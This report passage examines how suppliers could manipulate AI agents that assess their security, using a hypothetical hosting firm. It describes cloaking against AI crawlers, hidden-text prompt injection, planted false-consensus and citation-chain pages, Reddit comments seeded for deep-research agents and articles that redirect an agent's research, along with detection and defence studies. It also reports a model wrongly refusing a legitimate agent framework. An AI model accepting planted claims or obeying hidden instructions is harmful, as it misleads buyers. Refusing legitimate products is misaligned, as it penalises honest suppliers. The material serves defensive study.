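### Cloaking and blocked crawlers

Cloaking means serving automated visitors different content from what human visitors see. The server must first recognise that a visitor is automated. Many crawlers give their name in the user-agent header, a line of text sent with each request, but the name can be false. Other traces are harder to disguise, including the visitor's network address, how its software sets up an encrypted connection and how it moves around the page.

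Researchers have shown that such traces can reveal AI agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes sending AI tools to specially built websites to collect and analyse their fingerprints. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines traffic timing, network traces and browser behaviour to tell different AI agents apart. A server that can recognise AI agents could treat a buyer's AI assessor differently from the buyer's staff.

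*A Whole New World* (2025) presents an attack that takes this further step, sending people a harmless page and AI agents a malicious one. It argues that agents are attractive targets partly because their fingerprints are often so uniform. The attack shows that cloaking against AI agents is technically possible, but it is not an example of a company using it to improve a security score.

Khodayari and colleagues describe cloaking against AI agents as recent and not yet widespread. Their data can't show whether this is true, because a site that sent injected text only to certain AI agents would have shown their crawler a clean page. When they revisited pages with instructions in displayable parts, about a third of the instructions had disappeared. The owners may have removed them, or the sites may have recognised an automated browser and withheld them. To find out which, the researchers reloaded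 the pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand. They list the missing instructions as removed.

Blocking crawlers is much more ordinary than hidden instructions or cloaking. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid, though AI agents do not always obey it. A server can also refuse crawlers' connections. Cloudflare, which uses crawlers to score software applications, also lets its customers block AI crawlers with a single click.

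A company that blocks AI crawlers from its whole site would probably lose points under a rule like UNU's, since the assessor could verify fewer criteria. Selective blocking is more useful for gaming the assessment. Marlpit could leave its trust page open and block the page with the old breach notice. The assessor could then no longer read the notice, but human visitors still could, so Marlpit could deny having removed it.

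Blocking by itself is not good evidence of gaming. A company may want to stop AI firms from copying its articles and not realise that it has also shut out its customers' assessors. Treating the block as a sign of dishonesty would wrongly penalise such a company. It would be fairer to record the page as inaccessible and ask the company for access or a copy.

### Comparing what people and machines receive

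An assessor can detect much hidden text by comparing what a page displays with the text that its usual software extracts for the model. It opens the page in a normal browser, takes a screenshot and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image. A passage that appears in the extracted text but not in the OCR text deserves a closer look.

Hidden instructions can work because some PDF readers pass text that people can't see to the model, as Keuper's tests showed. Mistral's document reader passed on white and tiny text when given the original PDF, but not when given images of the same pages. ChatGPT and the common PDF tool PyMuPDF also passed on the hidden text, while Google's Gemini website did not. Two assessors' models could therefore receive different text from the same policy document.

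Gharami and colleagues used this comparison, together with a search for instruction-like phrases, on ten altered and ten clean papers. They sorted all 20 correctly. Ten clean papers are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, however. Even if the method wrongly flagged a quarter of clean papers, it would get all ten right with a chance of

0.75^10 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. Better evidence comes from PhantomLint, a tool by Murray that makes a similar comparison. According to Gharami and colleagues, it produced very few false alarms in tests on more than 3,000 documents, but it depends on the quality of the OCR and can be expensive to run on a large scale.

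An assessor could also give its model only the OCR text, which would remove fully invisible passages without having to detect them. Collu and colleagues warn that OCR makes mistakes and loses information from figures and formatted text. In a security policy, a misread digit could turn a 7-day patching deadline into a 1-day one. They also consider filtering out white text on a white background, but point out that an attacker could use a very faint colour instead.

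The assessor looks for cloaking by requesting the same page under more than one identity, for example once as a known AI crawler and once as an ordinary browser on a different network. *A Whole New World* describes PhishParrot, a crawler that uses a language model to choose an identity resembling the visitors a fraudulent site wants to attract. Changing only the name in the user-agent header may not be enough, because other traces can still reveal an automated visitor. A buyer could instead ask an employee to save a few important pages by hand.

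Pages also change between visits for legitimate reasons. A site may show different languages in different countries or test two versions of its home page. Requesting a page twice under the same identity shows how much it normally varies.

| What the company does | Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text | Comparing the page under different identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same hidden text to every visitor | Can reveal it | Misses it |
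| Shows AI agents a different page with all its text visible | Misses it | Can reveal it |
| Blocks AI crawlers but admits people | Has no page to compare | Can reveal it |
| Publishes a false claim that everyone can read | Misses it | Misses it |

A difference between versions does not prove manipulation. Many pages have image descriptions for blind visitors or menus that appear only after a click. Text addressed to AI systems can be innocent too. Unit 42's own article contains lines telling software not to follow the commands it discusses, and a careless filter might flag them. If a buyer has 1,000 honest suppliers, a comparison with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag ten of them.

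The assessor should therefore show the passage to a person before changing the score. A person can easily tell an instruction to award full marks from an image description, and a request not to copy the site's content has no bearing on the supplier's security. The assessor should also keep dated copies of every version it received, because the supplier can remove hidden text as soon as anyone asks about it.

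## Manufactured agreement between sources: the SearchGEO experiments

A company can make an openly stated false claim more convincing by having it repeated on several pages that appear to be by different authors. SearchGEO, a set of experiments published in June 2026, measured how often language models with web search accept planted pages of this kind. The models were recommending products and services, not scoring security, so the results apply only partly to Marlpit.

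### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners have long used search engine optimisation to adjust a page's wording and links so that it appears higher in search results. A system such as ChatGPT search reads several pages and writes a single answer, so a high position no longer guarantees that the reader sees what a page says. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the attempt to get a page's content into that answer. *AgenticGEO* (2026) explains that the keywords and links that help a page rank do not account for how a model combines and credits its sources.

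Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO in 2024 as a legitimate way for authors to rewrite pages so that AI answers would feature them more. Abuse followed within months. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes how one team planted instructions that changed the order in which a search assistant listed real brands, and how another got commercial search tools to promote nonexistent products.

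Later work moved from single pages to groups of pages. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) wrote an entry page styled as a buying guide and linked it to an official site, reviews, expert articles, news reports, forum threads and social media posts, all about the same fictional product. AI agents recommended the product more often with this network than with pages optimised individually.

Companies also sell this method as a service. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television exposed companies that posted fake reviews and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. Luo and Chen cite a newspaper report of the broadcast. It is evidence that such services exist, but not of how often they succeed.

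### How the experiments worked

For *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, legal problems and consumer technology. For each question they chose a false claim promoting an invented product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that product or service.

Thirteen models each answered all 44 questions seven times, once with genuine search results and once under each of six attack conditions. This gives 308 cases per model, of which 264 were attacks.

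The researchers placed their own software between the models and Google, and published nothing on the open web. The software returned up to ten saved results, with planted items replacing the top one or the top three. A model's first search always returned the saved list for the main question, so every attack reached the model. If the model searched again with a different enough query, it received genuine live results.

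The six conditions come from five attacks, one of which had two versions. The table gives the average success rate over all 13 models.

| Attack | What the model received | Equivalent for Marlpit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: instruction | A normal page with a concealed instruction to favour the product | A concealed order on the trust page to award full marks | 0.3% |
| Hidden text: false fact | The same page with a concealed false finding | A concealed sentence about backup tests that never took place | 2.4% |
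| Misleading snippet | A search summary praising the product, above a page that never mentions it | A summary promising prompt patching, above a page that does not | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or expert | A report by a security institute that does not exist | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing each other | An industry briefing, a news story and a forum thread that all praise Marlpit's patching | 24.8% |
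| Authority plus citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | The invented institute's report, with a review and a forum post that rely on it | 37.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, and people then edited them to remove signs of machine writing. The same model judged the answers, counting a recommendation as a success even if it came with a warning to consult a professional. Because GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 13 models tested, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of its answers, and the verdicts matched. After the researchers corrected one judging error, no model had recommended an invented target in the 572 clean runs.

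### Results by model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a target, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended one in 2 of 264 attacks (0.8%). Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of all attacks and in 72.7% of those that used false consensus. Each figure for one attack type on one model is based on only 44 answers, so one answer changes it by 2.3 percentage points.

On the ten models not made by Google, the citation chain worked at least as well as false consensus. Chen and colleagues infer that most models require an apparent authority as well as agreement between sources before they recommend something unfamiliar.

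The citation chain also succeeded much more often in consumer technology cases (65.7%) than in finance cases (18.2%). The technology questions covered products such as password managers and encrypted storage, so they are the closest of the four groups to a question about a hosting firm.

The two most resistant models seem to have had low rates for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on what it had learned in training. Relying on training would be poor protection in Marlpit's case, because a model's training data probably contain almost nothing about a small hosting firm.

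Luo and Chen obtained almost the opposite ranking, which gives buyers reason to doubt that an assessor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is safe. They took real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand name in the top three pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text almost unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to fool of the 12 models they tested, recommending the invented brand in 13.3% of cases, compared with 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

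Luo and Chen's main test was in Chinese, but most models had similar rates in a smaller English version, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their models also received ten fixed pages and could not search further, and most of the products were everyday purchases. The planted text may matter most, because Chen and colleagues fabricated whole pages, while Luo and Chen changed one name in genuine pages, which left Claude less to detect. When Luo and Chen tried wholly fabricated pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the 12 models that recommended fewer fake brands than it had with the altered pages.

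### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. The false consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Showing the model two or three copies of the same forged authority page made little difference. Those copies also replaced genuine results, so the loss of genuine evidence cannot by itself explain the rise seen with distinct sources.

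The researchers attribute the rise to the diversity of the sources. The figures do not show that the model was impressed by agreement as such, however. Suppose each page has a 39% chance of persuading the model on its own, whatever the other pages contain. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − 0.61² ≈ 63% with two pages, and
1 − 0.61³ ≈ 77% with three.

The measured rates, 55% and 77%, are close to this. Three different pages may have worked mainly as three separate chances to persuade the model, while a copy of a page that had already failed added nothing. If so, an assessor that gave no extra credit for agreement would still be vulnerable to each page separately.

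The position of the three planted pages had no significant effect, but Luo and Chen found that position did matter for a single page. At the top of the list, a single page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, but in any lower position it fooled the models they tested in only 1% to 4%. Perhaps a model can pass over one planted page far down the list more easily than three, though neither study tested this explanation.

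### Why false evidence succeeds where instructions fail

The two versions of the hidden text attack used the same visible page and hid the text in the same places. On Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction succeeded in 2.3% of cases and the hidden false fact in 18.2%. The difference is only seven answers, but another study using a different method found a difference in the same direction.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to rank restaurants, hotels and tour operators. An attacking model edited one web page up to 20 times, using the previous rankings as feedback, and left the other pages unchanged. The researchers measured how far the target business rose, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 roughly means a rise from outside the list to first place. False claims in the visible text scored 0.958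 on average, and instructions in the same position scored 0.208. This comparison covers only four combinations of question and model. Without any edits, the business never reached first place in 160 repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers protect their models. Safety training teaches a model to recognise and refuse commands in the material it reads, but a false finding contains no command. In Caville and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised the planted instructions and identified the page they came from, but neither model consistently recognised the false claims as manipulation.

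Hidden instructions raised ratings in the peer-review experiments, where the model judged a single document. In SearchGEO, the instruction promoted a product that the user had not mentioned, and nine other results competed with it. An assessor that reads one long policy is more like the peer reviewer, so 0.3% may underestimate how well a supplier's hidden instructions would work there.

In one of Caville and colleagues' tests, a tour operator manipulated its own website, which is the position Marlpit is in. The attacking model left the visible text unchanged and put claims in the titles of links. General praise earned the operator only an honourable mention. Specific invented figures, similar to those Claude Sonnet 5 had cited for rival operators, brought it to second place, but repeating them across many links pushed it out of the ranking again. A more selective version then brought it to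 first place. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the figure as the operator's own claim when the operator was second, but stated it as fact when the operator was first.

### Failed attacks that still shift the answer

An attack that does not win a recommendation may still make the answer more favourable. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0 (full agreement with a correct reference answer) to 1 (full adoption of the attacker's claim). They subtracted the score of the tested model's clean answer to the same question. They call a rise of 0.3 or more in a failed attack a "silent shift".

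Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of failed citation chain attacks, 9.6% of failed forged authority attacks and 8.8% of failed false consensus attacks. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended a target, had 8 silent shifts in 264 attacks. Some of these may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Failed hidden instructions produced silent shifts in 2.5% of cases although they made the average answer slightly more cautious, so a rate of two or three per cent, well below the 15.0% for citation chain attacks, may be mostly noise.

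Small shifts could matter more for a security score than for a recommendation. Suppose the clinics' assessor rates patching from 0 to 10 and reads the invented institute's report on Marlpit. The assessor might reject the report's conclusion but still write that outside opinion of Marlpit's patching is mixed, and give it 5 instead of 4. The attack would count as a failure on SearchGEO's main measure, even though it raised Marlpit's score by a point.

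Asking the model to check its own work may not reveal the problem. On the technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own compromised answers at an average of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model that had no information about the attacks rated the same answers at 0.30.

### The defensive prompt and the agent framework

Chen and colleagues tested two possible protections on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The prompt instructed the model to rank sources by reliability, confirm claims with two or three independent sources and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The second was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, which is software that gives a model standing instructions and tools.

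| Model | Success with no defence | With the defensive prompt | With OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt reduced the overall rate on every model but helped more against some attacks than others. On Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the success rate of hidden false facts from 18.2% to zero and that of false consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%. The success rate of the citation chain rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one answer. This is not surprising, since the attacker has already supplied the two or three seemingly independent sources that the model looks for.

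OpenClaw helped two models and slightly harmed the third. On Gemini 3 Flash, it more than doubled the success rate of forged authority, from 27.3% to 59.1%, but the researchers did not establish which part of the framework was responsible. They also had to modify OpenClaw because, as installed, it rarely let MiniMax M2.7 search, so the model was rarely exposed to misleading search results.

Luo and Chen's warning prompt did worse, raising the average rate of fake recommendations by 10.5 percentage points, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt told models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models consider a planted name they would otherwise have passed over. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect in the two models on which Luo and Chen could switch it off. In one of them, Qwen3.5-9B,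 the rate was 18 points higher with reasoning than without.

The two prompts were worded differently and tested on different models, so the results do not contradict each other. They do mean a buyer cannot assume a sensible-sounding warning will reduce manipulation.

### Rejecting a legitimate product

The main experiment would not have revealed whether a model avoided being fooled by rejecting nearly everything. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on agent skills. In ten scenarios, they asked for skills that would let OpenClaw do sensitive jobs such as handling payroll. They ran each scenario with and without three planted pages recommending a skill that did not exist.

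In the clean runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios. In eight, it denied that OpenClaw, or a skill for it, was a legitimate option, although OpenClaw is real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. With the planted pages, Claude still refused every time. GPT-5.4-mini, against which only 2 of 264 attacks had succeeded in the main experiment, accepted the invented skill in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it.

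Claude's rejections seem specific to OpenClaw and this kind of task. It rejected no legitimate products in three clean questions about another agent framework and eight about other developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the scenarios so that the agent would only read information, Claude no longer denied that OpenClaw was legitimate, though it still gave no useful answer in three of them. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate how often an assessor would reject an honest supplier, but they do show that a low attack success rate can come with false penalties. A new hosting firm that few websites mention could be wrongly rejected in the same way.

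Luo and Chen measured this drawback on a larger scale, using a filter that accepted a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten pages. The filter removed the invented brand in 90% of cases but discarded 52% to 73% of legitimate recommendations, depending on the model. Such a rule would mainly penalise small suppliers if applied to supplier assessments.

### From recommendations to security scores

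Planted pages can raise Marlpit's score only if the assessor finds them. Chen and colleagues made sure the model always found the pages and measured only whether it accepted their claims.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the search stage with Amazon product data in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. An attacker who changes a product's description may also change whether a search returns it. When the researchers attacked products ranked tenth, about a fifth dropped out at this stage. Products attacked with crude fixed instructions dropped out about twice as often, while roughly nine in ten remained when a model had written and refined the text. All seven attacks were prompt injections, so the study is weaker evidence about planted facts, which can look like ordinary content on the subject.

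Marlpit could probably get its pages found more easily than the maker of a password manager could, because few other pages mention Marlpit. Many established sites compete to answer a question about the best password manager. Ye and colleagues used a fictional product, so an agent that searched for it by name received only planted pages. A search for Marlpit would also return its real website and perhaps a report of the breach. An assessor such as UNU's confines some searches to the supplier's own site, where pages by an invented institute cannot appear.

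The products in SearchGEO were invented, and unfamiliarity seems to help an attacker. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that made-up clinical trials and expert endorsements were highly effective in promoting fictional brands. In Luo and Chen's tests, the fake brand succeeded in 81.7% of cases for restaurants but only 22.8% for phones and computers, where the models have more information about the real brands. A small hosting firm like Marlpit is closer to the restaurants, but unlike an invented product, it has a history that can contradict the planted pages. Luo and Chen's weakest attack on average was a planted paragraph on an otherwise genuine page, possibly because the page still named real brands and the model favoured those.

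SearchGEO counted a hesitant recommendation as a success, whereas a careful assessor might record a doubtful claim as unverified and give no credit for it. The planted pages also only had to add favourable claims about a product with no history. None of the attacks tried to make a model overlook a real breach, which Marlpit would need to do when the clinics ask about past incidents.

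## Planted comments on pages the organisation does not own

A planted page has no effect until an assessor's search finds it. A company can avoid this problem by adding a comment to a page that searches already return often, such as a popular Reddit thread. In May 2026, three researchers at Cornell Tech published a study of how well this works on deep-research agents, systems that run many web searches on one question and write a cited report. A later version added a test on health supplements. Like SearchGEO, the study tested the promotion of invented products and services, not security scores.

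Few researchers have examined planted comments. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies on the security of AI search systems and found only three that considered an attacker who edits other people's pages.

### The same pages for different questions

The Cornell researchers asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. Each topic had 11 to 33 questions, many of them rewordings of one another. All three agents got their search results from Google and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports.

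User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses that the agents retrieved, and more than half of them were from Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages when the wording of the question changed. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions on the same topic, Co-STORM retrieved 54 and OmniThink retrieved 40. One page came up for 16 of STORM's questions.

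This concentration makes the attack possible, because one comment can reach people who ask about the same subject in different words. But the concentration varied widely between topics. Of STORM's 163 pages, 48 came up for questions about cancelling Comcast, 6 for antivirus software and 1 for weight-loss supplements. Co-STORM and STORM plan their research differently, yet they had 37 of these pages in common, so one comment could influence both.

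### Altering the search results

The researchers placed their own software between the agents and the search service, and did not post anything online. The software added a short recommendation for an invented product to the end of the returned text only when an agent retrieved a chosen page.

In the main test, the agents saw only a search summary of about 25 words for each page, because Reddit blocks simple programs from loading its threads. The added text was about 13 words. This assumes the search engine would pick the planted comment for its summary, which a real attacker could not count on.

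The researchers also had an advantage in choosing the pages. For each agent and topic, they altered the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. The model that wrote the recommendations also saw 80% of the questions. A real attacker would have to guess what people ask and run trial searches. This may not be expensive, as Hal Triedman, one of the three researchers, told the publication Indicator in July 2026 that each run costs an attacker two cents.

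### How often the planted text got through

The table gives the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned it, counting only runs that retrieved the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

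The researchers state in the abstract that agents cited the planted text in 38% to 51% of reports, but the citation rates in their table run from 34% to 61%. The 38% to 51% range matches the table's last row, so it is the chance that a report mentioned the product once the agent had retrieved the altered text. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*, which covered the earlier version, describes the figure this way, while Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the product, which agrees with the 20% to 40% that Triedman gave Indicator.

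The researchers separate the attack into two steps:

chance of a mention = chance of exposure × chance of a mention given exposure

Exposure means that the agent retrieves the altered text. For STORM, this gives

0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of reports. An attacker can work on each step separately. Altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's exposure to 87.5% but hardly changed the chance of a mention given exposure, which went from 48.6% to 52.4%. The length of the text affected the second step more. On the Comcast questions, cutting it from 13 words to 8 lowered STORM's chance of a mention given exposure from 67% to 43%.

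The type of product mattered too. Among exposed runs, the agents mentioned an invented roadside assistance firm 45% to 100% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency 0% to 30% of the time. These rates come from few runs, but they suggest that agents accept an unknown name more readily in markets where unknown names are common. Small hosting firms are probably more like roadside assistance in this respect.

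A further test gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with some 130 planted words at the end. The researchers altered three threads per topic. Exposed agents mentioned the product 30% to 53% of the time, and the rate over all runs was 18% to 31%. The attack therefore does not depend entirely on the search summary. (The abstract presents the 30% to 53% as citation rates from altering an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's forums, but the table shows mentions from three threads.)

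A report can mention an invented product without recommending it. One report called an invented dating app the top choice, but another only listed an invented coin among newer cryptocurrencies. Luo and colleagues found that agents often cited a page without accepting its conclusion. They asked agents built on newer models (Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3) to compare five invented products, and planted three pages claiming that the third-best product was the best overall. The agents cited at least one of these pages in 99% or more of their reports. But they never chose the product when there were 18 ordinary pages on the subject, and chose it in only 6% of runs when there were 6. The ordinary pages in that experiment contradicted the planted ones, which was not necessarily the case in the Cornell tests. Even so, the Cornell figures may exaggerate how often planted praise would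 change a current agent's conclusion.

### Commercial agents and supplement forums

To attack a commercial agent, the researchers would have had to plant false text on the live web, which they considered unethical, so they instead counted how often agents cited user-generated content. On the same 176 questions, such content made up 12.1% of the citations by Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of those by OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). An assessor built on Google's agent would therefore seem more exposed to planted comments than one built on OpenAI's. But an agent may read pages it doesn't cite, and both companies may have changed their agents since the test.

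Some sellers already appear to use the method. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum, sellers of peptides and hormone therapy covertly spammed Reddit so that chatbots would pick up their posts. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) dates the moderators' ban on new standalone posts about these products to late May. The first draft of the Cornell study appeared that month, so it probably did not give the sellers the idea. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* adds that Wikipedia editors have noticed a flood of promotional content.

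The Cornell researchers tested this by putting 460 questions from supplement forums to Co-STORM and inserting text promoting a nonexistent compound into the search summaries. The agent retrieved the altered text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports. That was 10% of all reports and 46% of those where it had retrieved the altered text, compared with Co-STORM's 51% in the main test. The overall rate was much lower because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to an altered page.

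None of these tests accounted for moderation. According to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Reddit uses human reviewers and automated systems to find and remove manipulative posts. The Cornell researchers did not measure how many planted comments would survive long enough for a search engine to index them.

### Blocking and filtering

An agent can avoid planted comments by not reading user-generated pages. The researchers blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent did not search further to replace the blocked sources, so it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the average mark from a grading model fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such marks barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, but it leaves the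 size of the loss unknown. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves smaller forums open to the same attack.

Filters on incoming text did poorly. Software can detect the garbled text used in some earlier attacks because a language model assigns it a low probability, but planted comments are fluent. Given one altered and one genuine summary, three detectors of this kind picked out the altered one only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this required treating the more fluent text as suspicious. A filter that removed improbable text would have removed more genuine posts than planted ones.

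The researchers estimated that using a language model to check every retrieved page for planted comments would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and checking only user-generated pages by 7% to 11%. They did not test whether a model could recognise planted comments if asked to look for them.

Finally, they tried to detect the attack by comparing the finished report with a clean report on the same question. The attacked reports resembled their clean versions more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. This may make the attack look harder to detect than it is, because the clean reports were answering differently worded questions. It would have been fairer to compare clean reports on the same question. Even so, the method has little practical use, since a buyer who suspects an attack has no clean report to compare.

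### Articles that redirect the research

A planted page can also change what the agent looks up next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *FORGE* (July 2026) on GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that divides a question into subtasks, searches for each one and uses what it finds to write further questions. They prepared five articles for each of 25 questions. Each article moved step by step from an accepted fact towards a false conclusion, and the later ones cited the earlier ones as independent research. For a question about commercial nuclear fusion, the articles led the agent to investigate "sonofusion", which they presented as the new dominant approach.

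The researchers measured how much of the final report the attack had affected. A model extracted 30 claims from each report and judged which of them matched the planted articles. The claims had weights from 4, for a plain fact, to 8, for a claim that frames the whole topic:

severity = weight of the affected claims ÷ weight of all claims

Suppose a report contains 25 plain facts and 5 framing claims, and the attack has affected only the framing claims. The severity is

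(5 × 8) ÷ (25 × 4 + 5 × 8) ≈ 29%,

although only 17% of the claims are affected. Pan and colleagues chose these weights themselves and did not check them against readers' reactions. With five planted articles competing against real web pages, the average severity was 26.4%.

The researchers then swapped lists of subtasks between runs to see where the damage arose. With subtasks from a run that had one planted article, severity was 14.1% whether the later searches included one planted article or five. With subtasks from a run that had five, severity was 22.8% even when the later searches included only one. The articles therefore did much of their damage by influencing what the agent investigated.

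Pan and colleagues' defence is to repeat the original question to the model whenever it takes notes or writes new questions. On ten questions, this cut the severity from 38.5% to 18.3% and raised a measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62. The sample was small, and these questions were more vulnerable than the full set of 25. When they repeated the test on two other agents, the average fell from 7.5% to 4.0% on one and from 15.9% to 6.6% on the other. These averages are imprecise because the results varied so much between questions. The defence also would not exclude articles that an attacker writes to stay close to the original question.

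Luo and colleagues found an attack of this kind. One planted page introduced an invented measure of quality without naming the attacker's product, and two others reported that the product did well on it. The agents chose the product in 16% of runs when there were 18 ordinary pages on the subject, and in 28% when there were 6. They then tried a defence on two of the models, discarding any follow-up search that differed too much from the original question. The success rate stayed at 20%. A search about a measure of quality is a reasonable follow-up, and the agents often found the planted pages in their first round of searching. Pan and colleagues' defence repeats the question and does not discard searches, so this did not test it directly, but a plausible new criterion could get past both defences.

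### Forum posts about a little-known vendor

None of these researchers measured how often a security assessor reads forum posts. That probably depends on what the buyer asks. Suppose the clinics begin by asking a deep-research agent which hosting firms are suitable for patient records. Many other buyers ask similar questions, and the same few popular threads may turn up for all of them. The Cornell researchers tested something close to this, and a comment on one of those threads could help Marlpit get on the shortlist.

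Once the clinics ask about Marlpit by name, the situation changes. There may be no thread about such a small firm, in which case nobody can add a comment to one. But if Marlpit or anyone else starts a thread, few other pages compete with it, so a search for the company's name might return it almost every time. With STORM's rate of 48.6% given exposure, a thread that the agent retrieves in 5% of assessments would get its claim into

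0.05 × 0.486 ≈ 2%

of the reports, and one that it retrieves in 80% would get it into about 39%. The exposure figures are invented, but the gap between them matters far more than the differences between the three agents.

Luo and colleagues' experiment also suggests that obscurity helps an attacker, although not with every model. Cutting the number of ordinary pages from 18 to 6 raised the invented measure's success rate from 22.5% to 47.5% on Qwen3.8-Flash but left it at 30% on Kimi-K3.

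A claim in the report still has to affect the score. In its structured mode, UNU's tool looks for answers about encryption in the supplier's own documents, so it would rarely pick up forum praise for Marlpit's encryption. Cloudflare's crawlers may not read forums at all.

Fixed criteria should help against redirected research too. An agent asked only "How secure is Marlpit?" has to choose its own criteria, and it might choose an invented measure of security that a checklist the buyer wrote beforehand would not include. In Pan and colleagues' tests, questions that asked for a comparison of methods had a severity of 14.2%, against 35.1% for questions about future trends. They attribute the difference to the structure that a comparison imposes on the report, but they tested only five questions of each kind.

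### Sabotage by competitors

A competitor can also post claims about Marlpit, for example that it hid a second breach. Such a claim may reach the assessor more easily than praise would, because an assessor such as UNU's searches sites other than the supplier's own for reports of past incidents.

The claim may also affect the score more, since both Cloudflare and UNU's tool can mark a vendor down sharply for a serious breach. Marlpit's real breach four years ago makes a second one believable, and there may be no press coverage to contradict the rumour. A large company would be harder to damage this way, since a serious breach there would normally leave other traces.

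There is little direct evidence on sabotage. The closest is the Cornell test on supplements, in which the planted text disparaged the compound the user asked about and then praised an invented one. In one published example, the agent reported that some users had switched from the real compound to the invented one for better results. But the researchers counted only mentions of the invented compound, so the test does not show how often the agent described the real one less favourably.

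A competitor could even harm Marlpit by praising it. If several new accounts posted the same clumsy recommendation, an assessor that looks for manipulation might assume that Marlpit was responsible and wrongly penalise it. An assessor can rarely tell from a comment who wrote it, so a suspicious comment is poor grounds for marking down the company it favours.

Ignoring forums and blogs would remove much of this risk but would also exclude honest warnings. The allegations against Delve first appeared in a pseudonymous post on Substack, where anyone can publish. If Marlpit did hide a second breach, a customer might be the first to describe it, under a pseudonym on the same forum that a competitor would use.

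## Keeping page content from steering the assessor

A forum comment and a sentence on Marlpit's trust page both reach the assessor's model as text alongside the clinics' instructions. Some defences are meant to make the model treat that text only as evidence. Others limit the effect on the score when the model fails to do so.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that page content can be kept from steering a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language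 model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

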